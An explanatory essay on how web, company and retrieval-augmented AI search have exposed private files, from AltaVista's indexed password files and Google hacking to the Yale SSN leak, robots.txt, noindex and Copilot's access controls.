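# Lessons from early web search exposures for AI systems that search private data

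## How do web search, company search and AI retrieval find a document?

Search engines have been exposing private files since the mid-1990s. Somebody stores a document where a program can read it, the program adds it to a searchable index, and people who never knew the document existed start to find it. AltaVista, an early web search engine, exposed password files this way. Later, companies bought search engines for their own networks, and employees came across pay lists and performance reviews. Site owners, search companies and software makers have since responded with files listing what crawlers should not visit, controls on indexing, tools for removing results, and search that checks each user's permissions.

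Many AI assistants now do a similar job, searching a company's documents and passing what they find to a language model, which writes an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. The alternative is to train the model further on those files, but that requires access to its internal parameters, which many vendors do not give customers.

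Whether the older remedies still work for RAG depends on how each kind of search finds a document. For example, an analyst in a company's human resources (HR) department might save a spreadsheet called Pay 2026 in a shared folder. The spreadsheet has a row for each of the company's 900 employees and a column for base salary.

### Web search

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawling comes first because there is no central register of web pages. A crawler, a program that fetches documents automatically, finds new pages by following links from pages it already has. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages, but Google finds the vast majority of pages in its results without a submission.

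A web crawler normally has no account or password, so it receives what any anonymous visitor would. A page behind a login is usually out of its reach, and Pay 2026 stays off the web as long as the shared folder is inside the office network. But suppose the folder is on the company's public web server so that staff can open it from home, and some page links to it. The crawler follows the link and the server sends the file, as it would to anyone who typed the address. Before the crawler came, the file's only protection was that nobody outside knew where it was.

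Next the engine builds its index, the stored data it consults instead of the original documents. *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) describes the usual structure. For every term, the index lists the files that contain it and the exact positions where it occurs. The lists for "salary", "Reyes" and "84,000" each gain an entry for Pay 2026. Search is fast because the engine reads only the lists for the words in the query and doesn't open the files. But much of the spreadsheet's content now also exists in the index, outside the folder where HR put it.

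Ranking decides which of the matching files come first. Common keyword formulas score a file higher if it contains the query's words more often, and they give rare words more weight than common ones. In BM25, the formula that Büttcher and Clarke use, a word's weight is the logarithm of the total number of files divided by the number that contain the word. If 1,000 files in an index of 10,000 contain "report" and 100 contain "salary", then with base-10 logarithms "report" gets a weight of 1 and "salary" a weight of 2. A word that occurs in every file gets 0 and has no effect. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, so at the usual settings, ten occurrences in a file of average length score about twice as much as one. The counts cover every file in the index, whoever is searching. Google adds hundreds of other factors, including the user's location and language.

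### Company search

Company search uses the same machinery, but different employees are allowed to read different files, which makes the task harder. Operating systems and document stores usually record who may read what in an access control list (ACL). Microsoft's *Access Control Lists* defines an ACL as an ordered list of entries, each identifying a user or group and the rights the entry allows or denies. The ACL on Pay 2026 might have one entry that lets the HR group read and change the file, and another that lets the finance director read it.

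Without groups, an administrator would have to edit thousands of ACLs every time someone joined or left. With them, adding a new recruit to the HR group gives that person access to every file whose ACL has an entry for HR. However, the ACL alone is not enough to tell who can read a file. That also requires looking up who is in each group, and some groups contain other groups.

A company crawler therefore needs permission to open Pay 2026 and every other restricted file it indexes. *SharePoint Security* (Elenjickal, 2010) reports that the search engine in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, usually indexes through an account with full read access across the repository. Microsoft's *Configure default content access account (Office SharePoint Server)* recommends that administrators give this account read access only, so that it cannot alter anything.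 But read access is what matters for secrecy, and the resulting index contains material from every document, including those that only three people may open.

The search engine then has to check each employee's permissions at query time before showing results from that index. SharePoint compares each document's ACL with the searcher's identity and removes the documents that person may not read. According to Microsoft, its older Indexing Service for Windows first ran the query with the system's own rights, which returned every match, and then removed the documents the user had no right to see. If Sam in facilities and Priya in HR both search for "salary", the engine finds Pay 2026 both times but shows it only to Priya. Other designs copy the ACLs into the index beforehand (early binding) or check each result against the permissions in the source system (late binding).

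A separate index for each user, built with that user's own rights, would be safer because it could never include files the user isn't allowed to read. Büttcher and Clarke found that most of the desktop search tools they examined in 2005 worked this way, and they called the approach very secure. They rejected it for shared systems because it would repeat too much work. They noted that everyone can read about half of the files on a typical Unix machine, so each of those files would have to be indexed once per user, and making a single private file public would trigger an update in every user's index. A shared index avoids this repetition, but the secrecy of every restricted document then depends on the permission check.

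### Retrieval for a language model

Pay 2026 may not get into a RAG system because it is a spreadsheet. Microsoft's list of the file types in the semantic index of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, includes Word, PowerPoint, PDF, OneNote and web pages but not Excel. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for programmers who build such systems, lists no spreadsheet format either. But the contents can still get in through a copy in another format. Suppose the analyst exported the sheet to PDF for a board meeting and left the copy in the same folder.

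The system first cuts the PDF into chunks, passages that it indexes and retrieves separately. This is often unavoidable because the models that process the passages accept only short texts. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a working system that answers questions about American companies' annual reports. Its model accepts roughly a thousand characters, while the section on business risks in those reports averages 116,779. The builders cut 5,210 such sections into 508,714 chunks of 1,400 characters, each overlapping the next by 200. At the same settings, the PDF of Pay 2026 would yield about thirty chunks with about 35 employees in each. If the document's first line is "HR only", only the first chunk will contain it.

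Then the system converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. The system in *Beyond Similarity Search* uses 384 numbers per chunk. Two are enough to show the principle. Let the first number stand for how much a text is about money and the second for how much it is about time off. (In a real embedding the individual numbers have no such tidy labels.) An employee asks, "What are people earning?", and three texts get these positions:

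| Text | Money | Time off | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are people earning? | 3 | 1 | |
| Annual base pay by employee | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Earning an extra day of leave | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |

The similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin to the two positions. It is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For the pay text, the sum is 3×4 + 1×2 = 14, which divided by about 14.14 gives 0.99. For the leave text, it is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. The pay text therefore ranks first, although it shares no word with the question. A plain keyword engine would have ranked the leave text first because it contains "earning".

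Real embeddings behave similarly. OpenAI's guide compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question but scores 65% for similarity in meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest word overlap, 40%, but scores only 28% for similarity in meaning.

The search passes on the k best-scoring chunks, called the top-k. *Beyond Similarity Search* uses a k of 8, and OpenAI's service returns at most 10 chunks by default and up to 50 on request. Unless the builder sets a minimum score, the search returns the closest chunks even when none is a close match. The system puts the chunks into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its reply from both. The builders of the annual-report system instructed their model to answer only from the excerpts, cite a filing for every claim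 and stay under 300 words. In the Pay 2026 case, the employee who asked what people earn might get a paragraph with the salary range in each department, without opening a file, choosing one from a list or knowing that a pay spreadsheet existed.

Some of these systems still use keyword ranking. Tang and colleagues describe hybrid retrieval, which merges the rankings from a keyword search and an embedding search, as a robust default because keyword search is often safer for names, identifiers and other rare terms. They also describe agents, systems in which the language model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. One question can then lead to a series of searches, each worded by the model.

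The similarity calculation doesn't depend on who is asking, so the same question from two people produces the same embedding and the same nearest chunks. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a company which sets up retrieval becomes responsible for documents that other people wrote for other purposes, and must therefore control access to each document. Copilot does this. Microsoft builds one index for the whole organisation but returns a result only to users who already have permission to read the source. A programmer who assembles a RAG system from parts has to add a similar control.

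### Access, findability and intent

Three similar questions about the file Pay 2026 have different answers: whether Sam has permission to open it, whether Sam can find it, and whether anyone intended Sam to have it.

The ACL determines who can open a file, and some software has a separate setting for who can find it through search. In Google Drive, according to Google's *Set general access sharing options for your organization*, an administrator can make new files available by default to everyone in the organisation who has the link, or also let everyone in the organisation find them through search. The standard default, Restricted, does neither. A link-only file still appears in search results if another searchable file links to it. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Copilot. A company-wide link does not add a file to the shared index, but when someone clicks the link, that adds the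 file to their personal index.

Unix users have long treated finding a file and having permission to read it as separate things. Büttcher and Clarke point out that to search a file in the traditional way, a person must be able both to locate it in the directory tree and to read it. Owners sometimes let people pass through a directory without listing its contents, so that only those who know a file's name can open it. Pay 2026 was in the same position on the public web server before the crawler came. Anyone could open it, but almost nobody could find it, so it seemed private to insiders. A search engine can expose such a file without any change to its permissions.

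Intent is harder, because no system records it. An ACL records what somebody set, perhaps years ago and for another reason. For example, the shared folder may once have held the office floor plans, and an administrator may have given all staff the right to read it. If files saved there take on the folder's permissions, 900 people can open Pay 2026, which the analyst meant for three colleagues. Microsoft promises that Copilot presents only data that each individual can access, and it could keep that promise here while Copilot tells Sam what everyone earns. Permissions that are technically valid but wider than anyone intended are usually called oversharing.

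Most remedies devised since the 1990s deal with only one of these matters. Hiding a file from search, for instance, leaves it open to anyone who has the address. A remedy is therefore relevant to RAG only if the failure it addressed also occurs there.

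## What did early search engines expose, and who was held responsible?

When a search engine turned up a private file, people disagreed about whether to blame the owner who had left it open or the engine that had made it easy to find. The argument began within weeks of AltaVista's launch and lasted fifteen years.

### The AltaVista password files

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, opened AltaVista to the public on 15 December 1995. Its crawler, Scooter, could fetch up to 1,000 documents at once, according to Tech Monitor. Louis Monier, who wrote Scooter, wanted it to retrieve the contents of the entire net.

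On 26 December Mark Loveless described a "nasty little trick" to a security mailing list, and David Klur (1995) passed the message on the next day. A friend of Loveless had typed this into AltaVista:

root: 0:0 sync: bin: daemon:

The search terms come from the Unix password file, which has one line for each account on a machine, with the user's name, some identification numbers and, in those days, often the encrypted password. Root is the administrator's account, with the numbers 0 and 0, while sync, bin and daemon are accounts that come with the system. Nearly every password file contains all of these terms and few other documents do, so the query was an effective way to find password files.

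The friend copied several encrypted root passwords from the results and ran CrackerJack, a program that encrypts each word in a list and looks for a match. With a half-megabyte word list, he found a root password in under 30 minutes. He never contacted the site he was attacking, because AltaVista's index held all the text he needed. Loveless then tried a few variations and found dozens of password files. Klur added a simpler method, searching for every address containing "etc/passwd", the file's usual location.

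Loveless traced the problem to how administrators set up FTP (file transfer protocol), an older way of offering files for download. Many sites ran an FTP server and a web server on the same machine. The FTP software needed a list of accounts, so administrators often copied the regular password file into one of its folders. The FTP server would not give that copy to an anonymous visitor, but the web server would. Some copies did little harm because they contained only account names. In other cases, outsiders could not open the file, but its full text was still in AltaVista's index.

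In early February 1996 Joe Dellinger, who worked at the oil company Amoco, repeated the search and was relieved to find that most of the hits were legitimate documents about Unix security. He then searched for wording typical of notices on confidential source code, such as "unpublished proprietary", and those results frightened him more. John Messerly (1996) copied Dellinger's account to a mailing list about web robots, and Monier (1996) confirmed the story the same evening. He wrote that AltaVista had heard about it early, had warned "the appropriate people" and no longer indexed the password file. AltaVista's crawler, Scooter, logged any other password files it found, and Monier would "eventually" contact their owners.

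AltaVista had stopped exposing the files through its own index, but some were still open on their owners' servers, where another crawler or a curious person could fetch them. The fix was also hard to extend to other private material. A program can easily skip password files because they have a standard name and location, but confidential source code and love letters have neither. Monier had already conceded in a message of 16 January 1996 that, without strong conventions for naming directories and files, a robot could hardly tell in advance what to leave out.

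### How did crawlers reach files that nobody had linked to?

Monier wrote that January message because users of Cypherpunks, a mailing list about privacy and cryptography, and of other lists suspected AltaVista of indexing every file it could find on a site, linked or not. In *Spiderspace*, Timothy May (1996) described a personal letter that turned up in an AltaVista search after its recipient left it several folders deep in a publicly accessible directory. Johnathan Corgan (1996), who had written the letter, corrected the details the same day. It was a private e-mail more than a year old, and the recipient had exposed it by accident. Corgan found the episode funny, but she was embarrassed.

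Monier replied that Scooter only followed links. The server, however, could create links that no person had written. Suppose a company's web server has a folder called "staff", which holds a public page of office holidays and, by mistake, the spreadsheet Pay 2026. When a visitor asks for the folder itself, the server looks for an index page, usually named index.html. If there is none and directory browsing is on, the server generates a page that links to every file in the folder. Once anyone publishes the folder's address, a crawler that only follows links will reach Pay 2026 in two steps. Monier admitted that this had "led to embarrassing situations", but said it was not intentional.

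The suspicion returned in November, when David Skillicorn of Queen's University in Canada reported in the RISKS Digest, an online forum about computing hazards, that a search had turned up administrative files in a well-known computer science archive. No page linked to them. Prentiss Riddle (1996), in *Alta Vista may or may not harvest unadvertised documents*, described the allegation that the crawler took a known address, cut off the file name and requested the folder from the server. In the example, it would go from a holidays page to its "staff" folder even if no one had published the folder's address.

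AltaVista denied the claim. Skillicorn told Riddle that his information was second-hand, though from somebody he trusted. The first results of a small experiment by Riddle supported AltaVista, but he could not be sure because he did not know how soon the crawler would visit. The evidence in their exchange did not settle the question.

This hardly mattered to site owners, because others did trim addresses. David Chess (1996), a researcher at IBM, said that the one spider he had written could do so as an option, though he had so far used it only on IBM's pages. He had not thought that anyone might see this as an attack on privacy. John Cronin (1996), who supported users at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trimmed addresses by hand all the time, whenever a page had no button to the main page.

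Addresses also leaked in ways unrelated to trimming. Nelson Minar (1996) put the archive of a private class mailing list on the web and "figured obscurity would keep it safe". AltaVista's crawler found the page within six hours of his e-mailing the class about it. He guessed that a student had bookmarked it and then put the bookmark file online. A reader in Slashdot's *The Problem of Search Engines and "Sekrit" Data*, a 2001 discussion on a technology news site, described another route. If a secret page links to an outside site and someone clicks the link, the browser sends that site the secret page's address. Many sites published visitor statistics that included those addresses, so a crawler that read the statistics would have the address of the secret page even though its owner had never linked to it.

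### From web pages to spreadsheets

Early engines mostly indexed web pages, so a spreadsheet or database file on a public server had some accidental protection. Around 2000 that protection began to disappear. The Register's *Crackers use search engines to exploit weak sites* reported that HotBot, an engine owned by Lycos, let anyone restrict a search to files with a given extension, such as .dat. An enthusiast showed the reporter a file on the servers of an internet provider, Lanline, that listed the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of several hundred people in plain text. Lanline found that a shopping site it once hosted had left the file behind when the site moved or closed. Lanline's copy was taken down after the reporter called. Lycos kept the feature, which it considered useful, and said operators had an obligation to secure their data.

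In November 2001 Google, which had added PDF files early that year, began indexing Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents and several other formats. On 16 November Vincent Gaillot (2001), a French student, posted *How to use Google to find confidential informations* to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, describing what he had found by trying out search phrases. Ten days later Paul Festa's (2001) CNET article *Google, others dig deep--maybe too deep* reported that owners surprised to find their pages in Google's results were taking them down or securing them.

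The files had been on public servers all along, but Google's crawler had become able to read more of them. Christopher Klaus, the founder of Internet Security Systems, told Festa that the problem was worse than in the days of the AltaVista password files because there were "a lot more targets". Copilot skips Excel files, so for now Pay 2026 has similar accidental protection.

### Google hacking

Johnny Long, a security researcher at Computer Sciences Corporation, started collecting revealing Google queries in December 2002 and officially opened the Google Hacking Database in October 2004, according to Bishop Fox's *Google Hacking History*. Route Fifty's *'Google hacking'* (2005) reported that he had more than 1,300 queries by July 2005. The queries found login pages, security logs, networked printers and cameras, and servers that might still have their default passwords.

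*Online Search Engines Help Lift Cover of Privacy* (Noguchi, 2004), a Washington Post article, reported that simple search strings including "xls" or "ssn" often brought up spreadsheets of Social Security numbers, and that adding "total" often brought up financial ones. Edward Skoudis, a security consultant, told Noguchi that he had found a spreadsheet with 10,000 Social Security and credit card numbers on a client bank's site. The bank had configured its server correctly, but an employee had put the file on the public side. When Skoudis confronted the executives, they told him to "just fix it, damn it". Long estimated that tens of thousands of sites had similar problems.

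Owners had little chance of noticing. A crawler's visit is legitimate and sets off no alarm, and a Google search doesn't touch the owner's server, so the server has no record of it. The man who cracked a root password from AltaVista's index had also searched without touching the owner's server.

Long called the people whose mistakes he collected "googledorks". OffSec, the training company that took over the catalogue in 2010, says in its *Google Hacking Database* that he coined the word to make clear that the fault lay with whoever had misconfigured the site, often unintentionally, and not with Google. The word later came to mean the query itself. Other search engines also returned exposed credit card numbers, and Search Engine Watch's *Stolen Credit Card Numbers in Web Engines* complained that news reports often named only Google.

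### The Yale file

The clearest and latest case is that of Yale University, where someone created a file in 1999 with the names and Social Security numbers of 43,000 people, mostly staff but also students and about 1,200 alumni. In 2005 Yale moved the file to an FTP server used mainly for open-source materials. Google could not index it until September 2010, when it extended its search to FTP servers. The file stayed in Google's index until 1 July 2011, the day after someone listed in it came across it while searching for his own name. *Yale notifies 43,000 that their Social Security Numbers were exposed* (Dissent, 2011), a post on DataBreaches.net, takes its chronology from Yale's letter to the attorney general of New Hampshire.

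Yale blocked the server from the internet, deleted the file and scanned the rest of the machine. Deleting the file did not by itself remove its contents from Google's index, but Google confirmed that its engine no longer stored anything from it. Yale notified everyone affected and paid for two years of credit monitoring. It had no sign that anyone had misused the Social Security numbers, but it could not check. According to Yale Daily News' *Breach put Yalies SSNs in Google searches* (2011), Google would not say how many times users had opened the file.

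Len Peters, Yale's head of information technology, told the paper that the file was "pretty well hidden" because it and its folder had innocuous names. Such names make a person browsing folders less likely to open a file, but a search engine indexes the contents, so each of the 43,000 names in the file was a possible search term.

Peters also said that his department had not known about Google's change, and that other search engines, such as Yahoo, still did not index FTP servers. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Alumni data exposed in online breach* mentions similar breaches at Purdue University and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee within the previous year, and says Google had not notified users. In eCampus News' *Google search change leads to major higher-ed security breach* (2011), experts said that campuses should adjust more quickly to such changes.

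The file's obscurity had in effect protected it for five years, until another company improved its product. A company that connects an AI assistant to its old shared folders can cause the same kind of change for its own staff.

### The dispute over responsibility

Search companies generally placed responsibility on the people who put the information online. Monier wrote in January 1996 that anyone with a browser could do what a robot does, and that the usual danger was "clueless Web masters". In 2001 David Krane, a Google spokesman, told Festa: "The primary burden falls to the people who are incorrectly exposing this information." In 2004 Craig Silverstein, Google's chief technology officer, told Noguchi that with more than three billion sites to cover, the company could not police the web and did not want to.

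Reinier Post (1996) gave the reasoning behind this position more carefully than the companies did. He argued that a server cannot know the purpose of a request, which may come from a person, an indexer or a secret service. In his view, only the permissions an owner sets therefore show who may read a file, and leaving it unlinked does not. He had occasionally browsed other people's directories on Unix systems and found things not meant for him. He stopped reading out of courtesy, but considered it the owners' mistake.

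Post then considered a harder case. User A lets everyone on a shared computer read A's files, and user B, through a configuration error, runs a web server that exposes the whole machine to the internet. An indexer, C, finds A's files. Post held that A should blame B, not C, and should be able to have the files removed from C's index. That seems right but incomplete. A's permissions were sensible when only users of the shared computer could read the files, but they no longer matched what A wanted once the files were on the internet.

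The critics accepted that the files were open. May argued that finding such files had once meant taking the time to rummage through subdirectories, and that search engines had made it trivial. Gary McGraw, an expert on software security, told Festa that Google's engineers had thought about how cool the new feature was "without thinking about security". The Yale case supports the critics, because strangers could already open the file before September 2010, yet the change that month clearly made a difference.

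It is less clear what the engines should have done. One Slashdot reader discussed a filter that would keep pages with credit card numbers out of the index. Another objected that it would also catch innocent pages with long strings of digits, and that some pages, such as one with the first 2,000 digits of pi, would be slow to check. A filter in one engine would also leave the file open to all the others. Still, the companies did more than their statements suggested. AltaVista skipped password files, and Google offered a tool for removing pages. Long told Route Fifty in 2005 that Google seemed, for the first time, to be blocking some searches known from automated attacks. Network Computing's *Minor Google Security Lapse Obscures Ongoing Online Data Risk* reports that Google offered to contact the hosting company when users found a page listing their Social Security, credit card or bank account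 numbers. Most of this help came after the exposure, and The Independent wrote that Google removed such pages "only when told".

Advance notice would have been easier than filtering. Google knew when it was about to index FTP servers, and if it had announced this to the people who ran them, with time to respond, Yale would have had a chance to check its server. Many owners would still have missed the announcement or forgotten what was on their machines.

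Some participants put part of the blame on a third group, the makers of server software. Steven Bellovin (1996), a security researcher at AT&T, argued that a server should refuse to show any directory without an index page, and more generally that people should be able to retrieve a file only if someone had "taken positive action" to make it available. Under that rule, a forgotten file would stay private unless its owner mistakenly took a step to make it available.

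American authorities treated the owners as responsible. An FBI spokesman told Noguchi that he did not know what law a person would break just by searching, though misusing the results was another matter. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had by then settled cases with Eli Lilly, Microsoft and the clothing company Guess over their failure to take "reasonable" measures to protect medical or financial information. One of its officials said that a business could be liable in the same way for leaving customer data on an unsecured server. Yale itself sent the letters and paid for the monitoring.

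Holding owners responsible makes sense because they can close the file, but it did little for the people named in it, who usually had no control over it. Corgan could not have protected the e-mail he had sent, and the Yale alumni could not have deleted a file they had never heard of. It also did not address harms that involved no careless owner. Christophe Tronche (1996), a computer scientist at the University of Paris-Sud, worried less about private files than about robots gathering harmless facts that a person had left behind at one employer after another. The collection could reveal something nobody had decided to publish, even if each fact was public on purpose.

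### What owners learned about obscurity

David Morris (1996) argued that putting an index page in every folder removes almost all of the risk, because a stranger would then have to guess the file names. Chess replied that the owner might accidentally erase the index page, misspell its name, forget it in one folder, or use the name that another brand of server expects. A crawler would need to visit only once during such a lapse to find the files. Chess allowed that the risk might be small enough to accept, depending on how secret the files were, but thought that relying on index pages was a weak policy.

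Steve Neruda (1996), an internet consultant, also turned off automatic listings, but only to control how his site looked, and he warned against confusing this with security. He recommended protecting private documents with passwords, certificates or restrictions on network addresses, and keeping them apart from public material, on a separate server if possible. He also suggested descriptive server names, so that an employee about to share an address would see that the material was confidential. An instruction telling crawlers to stay out was no substitute, because it did not block access and could show intruders which folders might interest them.

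Separate servers still depend on people putting files in the right place, as the bank's spreadsheet showed. So after the breach, Yale also began scanning its servers for Social Security numbers and other sensitive data, and removing the files it found.

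## Did telling crawlers to stay out protect private files?

When AltaVista opened, site owners could already tell crawlers which addresses not to visit by listing them in a text file named robots.txt on the server. Steve Neruda thought such instructions were no substitute for passwords, and so did Martijn Koster, who wrote the standard for them.

### What robots.txt was for

The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) traces the idea to trouble with crawlers in 1993 and 1994. Some swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others crawled areas that were no use to them, such as temporary files, deep trees of generated pages, and scripts that did something when visited, like recording a vote. Crawlers were overwhelming Koster's own site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Koster (1994) announced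 the standard on 3 July 1994 as a method of "guiding robots away" from parts of a server. He recommended it for large archives, temporary information and sites that did not want robots, but did not mention secrets.

The people who wrote crawlers agreed on the standard through a mailing list, and no official body backed or enforced it. They chose a single file because any server could offer one and a crawler could read it with one request. They acknowledged the drawback that only the server's administrator could edit it. The analyst who saved Pay 2026 in a folder on the web server could not have added a rule for it without asking the administrator.

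### How does a crawler read the file?

Suppose the company wants search engines to list its page of office holidays but to skip everything else in the staff folder. Its robots.txt might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/
Allow: /staff/holidays.html

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler should fetch this file before anything else on the site. It looks for a group of rules under its own name and, if it finds none, uses the group marked with an asterisk. Then it compares each address it might visit with the rules, character by character from the start. The address /staff/pay-2026.xlsx begins with /staff/, so a crawler that follows the rules skips it. The holidays page matches two rules, one of 7 characters and one of 20, and the longer one applies, so the crawler may fetch the page. It may also fetch any address that matches no rule.

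*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) set out this procedure as RFC 9309, the first official internet standard for robots.txt. Until then the details had varied. An earlier draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996), applied the first matching line, whatever its length. A crawler built to that draft would reach the Disallow line first and skip the holidays page.

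Small mistakes in the rules can leave private files open to crawlers. ExampleBot has its own group, so the asterisk group does not apply to it. An administrator who added that group to keep ExampleBot out of the drafts folder has also let it into the staff folder. The standard also recommends case-sensitive matching, so a rule for /staff/ doesn't cover /Staff/, even on a server that treats the two as one folder.

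Blocking access to robots.txt can backfire too, by cancelling every rule in it. In 1996 Koster recommended that a crawler stay away from the whole site if the server refused to show it the file, but RFC 9309 lets a crawler treat a refusal like a missing file and fetch anything.

Even a correct robots.txt file is only a request. Koster wrote in 1996 that it was "solely up to the visiting robot" to read the instructions and follow them, and that owners who relied on them in place of proper authentication might expose restricted information. He added that the file could reveal addresses that no page linked to. In his own example, a fictional site's file disallows /org/plans.html for most robots, so anyone who opens the file learns that the site has a page of plans. The file also disallows Jim's home page for those robots, but it doesn't name the page, because its last line disallows everything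 not already allowed.

A site owner can list the public pages and disallow crawlers from the rest of the site, but search engines will then skip each new public page until somebody adds it to the list. Anyone with a browser can still open the disallowed pages.

RFC 9309 repeats both warnings more bluntly: "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Koster and his co-authors advise owners to protect the addresses with a real security measure, such as a password. Google estimated that about half a billion websites relied on robots.txt by 2019.

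### Do AI crawlers follow it?

TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, measures how often AI bots visit pages that robots.txt disallows. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives its figures for the first half of 2026 on page fetchers, which load a single page when a chatbot needs it to answer a question. About 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed URLs. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, did so on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it.

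TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every such visit as a bypass, even when the operator never promised to comply. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request. Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. The dispute resembles Reinier Post's 1996 argument that a server cannot know the purpose of a request. A fetcher acting for one reader is in some ways more like a browser than a crawler, and Koster designed his rules for programs that roam a site on their own.

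That excuse doesn't cover programs that gather pages in advance. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues ran controlled experiments with the robots.txt files of their own institution, Duke University, and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some categories, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The researchers have no commercial stake in the answer, and their findings are consistent with TollBit's.

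A rule telling crawlers to stay out reduces server traffic considerably even if only most bots follow it. It isn't enough to protect a private file such as Pay 2026, because a single bot that ignores the rule can copy the file in one visit.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a line that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, has added to the robots.txt files it manages. The line lets site owners state separately whether they accept use in search, in AI answers and in training. It is still a request, but Cloudflare can also block traffic on its network before it reaches the site. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on newly added domains.

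### Why could a blocked page still appear in results?

A robots.txt rule covers fetching a page, but a search engine can still list an address it has never opened if it has found links to it elsewhere. A stranger could learn from the pay spreadsheet's address alone what the file was and where to get it.

To keep a page out of results, an owner can add an instruction called noindex to the page's code. Google's *Block Search Indexing with noindex* promises that once its crawler has read the instruction, Google will drop the page from its results entirely, no matter who links to it. The tag originally worked only in web pages, so it was no help with a spreadsheet or a PDF. In July 2007 Crow (2007), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, announced that Google would also accept the instruction in the header, the technical information that a server sends along with any file. The company could set its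 server to send this line with Pay 2026:

X-Robots-Tag: noindex

Unlike robots.txt, an instruction sent with the file itself doesn't require the owner to publish a list of what crawlers should avoid. Only someone who already has the file's address can see the instruction.

However, a robots.txt block prevents noindex from working. If an administrator disallows the staff folder in robots.txt and also puts noindex on everything inside it, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never fetches the files, so it never sees noindex. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's warning that such a page may still appear in the results if other pages link to it. For noindex to hide the page, the administrator has to remove the robots.txt block. Even then, Google notes, the crawler may take months to revisit an unimportant page.

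Noindex works only if the search company first fetches the private file. That is acceptable for an outdated price list but a poor way to protect salary data. Crow described a tag for pages that expire on a set date, after which a page would stop showing in results but remain in Google's systems. A password avoids this problem because neither the crawler nor a stranger receives the file.

### What happened when the search engine was the site's own?

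In *The Insecure Indexing Vulnerability* (2005), the security researcher Amit Klein described a way to reach private files that instructions to outside crawlers did not cover. Many sites had their own search box, and some of the programs behind these boxes read files directly from the server's disk instead of crawling the site. Klein named Swish-e, Perlfect, WebGlimpse and a toolkit from Verity among the products that could work this way.

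Such a program would index a press release uploaded before its publication date, even though no page linked to it. It would also index files that the web server was set to withhold from visitors, because it bypassed the web server. Visitors could then learn about the files, and sometimes read parts of them, through the search box. The Register's *Insecure indexing risk dissected* pointed out that the method also got around robots.txt. In the Pay 2026 case, Google would skip the staff folder as instructed, while the company's own search box would offer the spreadsheet to anyone who typed "salary".

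MITRE, an American non-profit, now lists this flaw in its catalogue of common software weaknesses. The flaw occurs when people can search an index of private documents without having permission to see the originals. MITRE considers the risk greatest when results include the text around the search terms.

Klein preferred that site search engines crawl from outside, so that they would receive only what an anonymous visitor would. Owners who wanted to index files directly could run the search program under an account that couldn't read the restricted ones. He also asked search engine makers to check the web server's access rules before indexing a file, but conceded that this would not keep out unlinked files, which anybody could open.

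He also suggested a simple test. The owner puts a file containing a made-up word in a folder, waits for the index to refresh, and searches for the word. If the file turns up, the search engine is indexing files that no page links to. A company could test an AI assistant similarly by asking it about an invented project described only in a folder that the assistant should ignore.

### How do companies hide files from Copilot?

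Microsoft offers similar exclusion rules to organisations that want to use Copilot before they have finished checking who can read what. Both main tools for this apply to SharePoint sites, where teams store their files.

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a setting that limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 sites whose permissions administrators have reviewed, plus material the user already has some connection to, such as files they have edited, sites they visit often and documents colleagues shared with them directly. In Microsoft's example, Alex is a marketing specialist at an invented company whose budgeting site has loose permissions because hardly anyone knows about it. When Alex asks Copilot about budgets, it answers from that site. After an administrator turns on the restriction and leaves the site off the list, Copilot no longer uses the site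 to answer the same question.

Restricted Content Discovery does the opposite, leaving everything searchable except the sites that an administrator marks. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says that the setting does not change permissions, so a user with access can still open the files. The content also stays in the index, because other tools, such as those for legal searches, rely on the index. A search started within the site still finds its files, and Copilot in Word can still summarise a document that the user has open. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting may take over a week to take full effect.

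Unlike robots.txt, these settings do not depend on crawlers choosing to comply, because Microsoft runs the search service and applies the rule itself. They also reveal less than robots.txt does. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search*, Copilot users see a message that their administrator has restricted certain sites, but the message does not name them.

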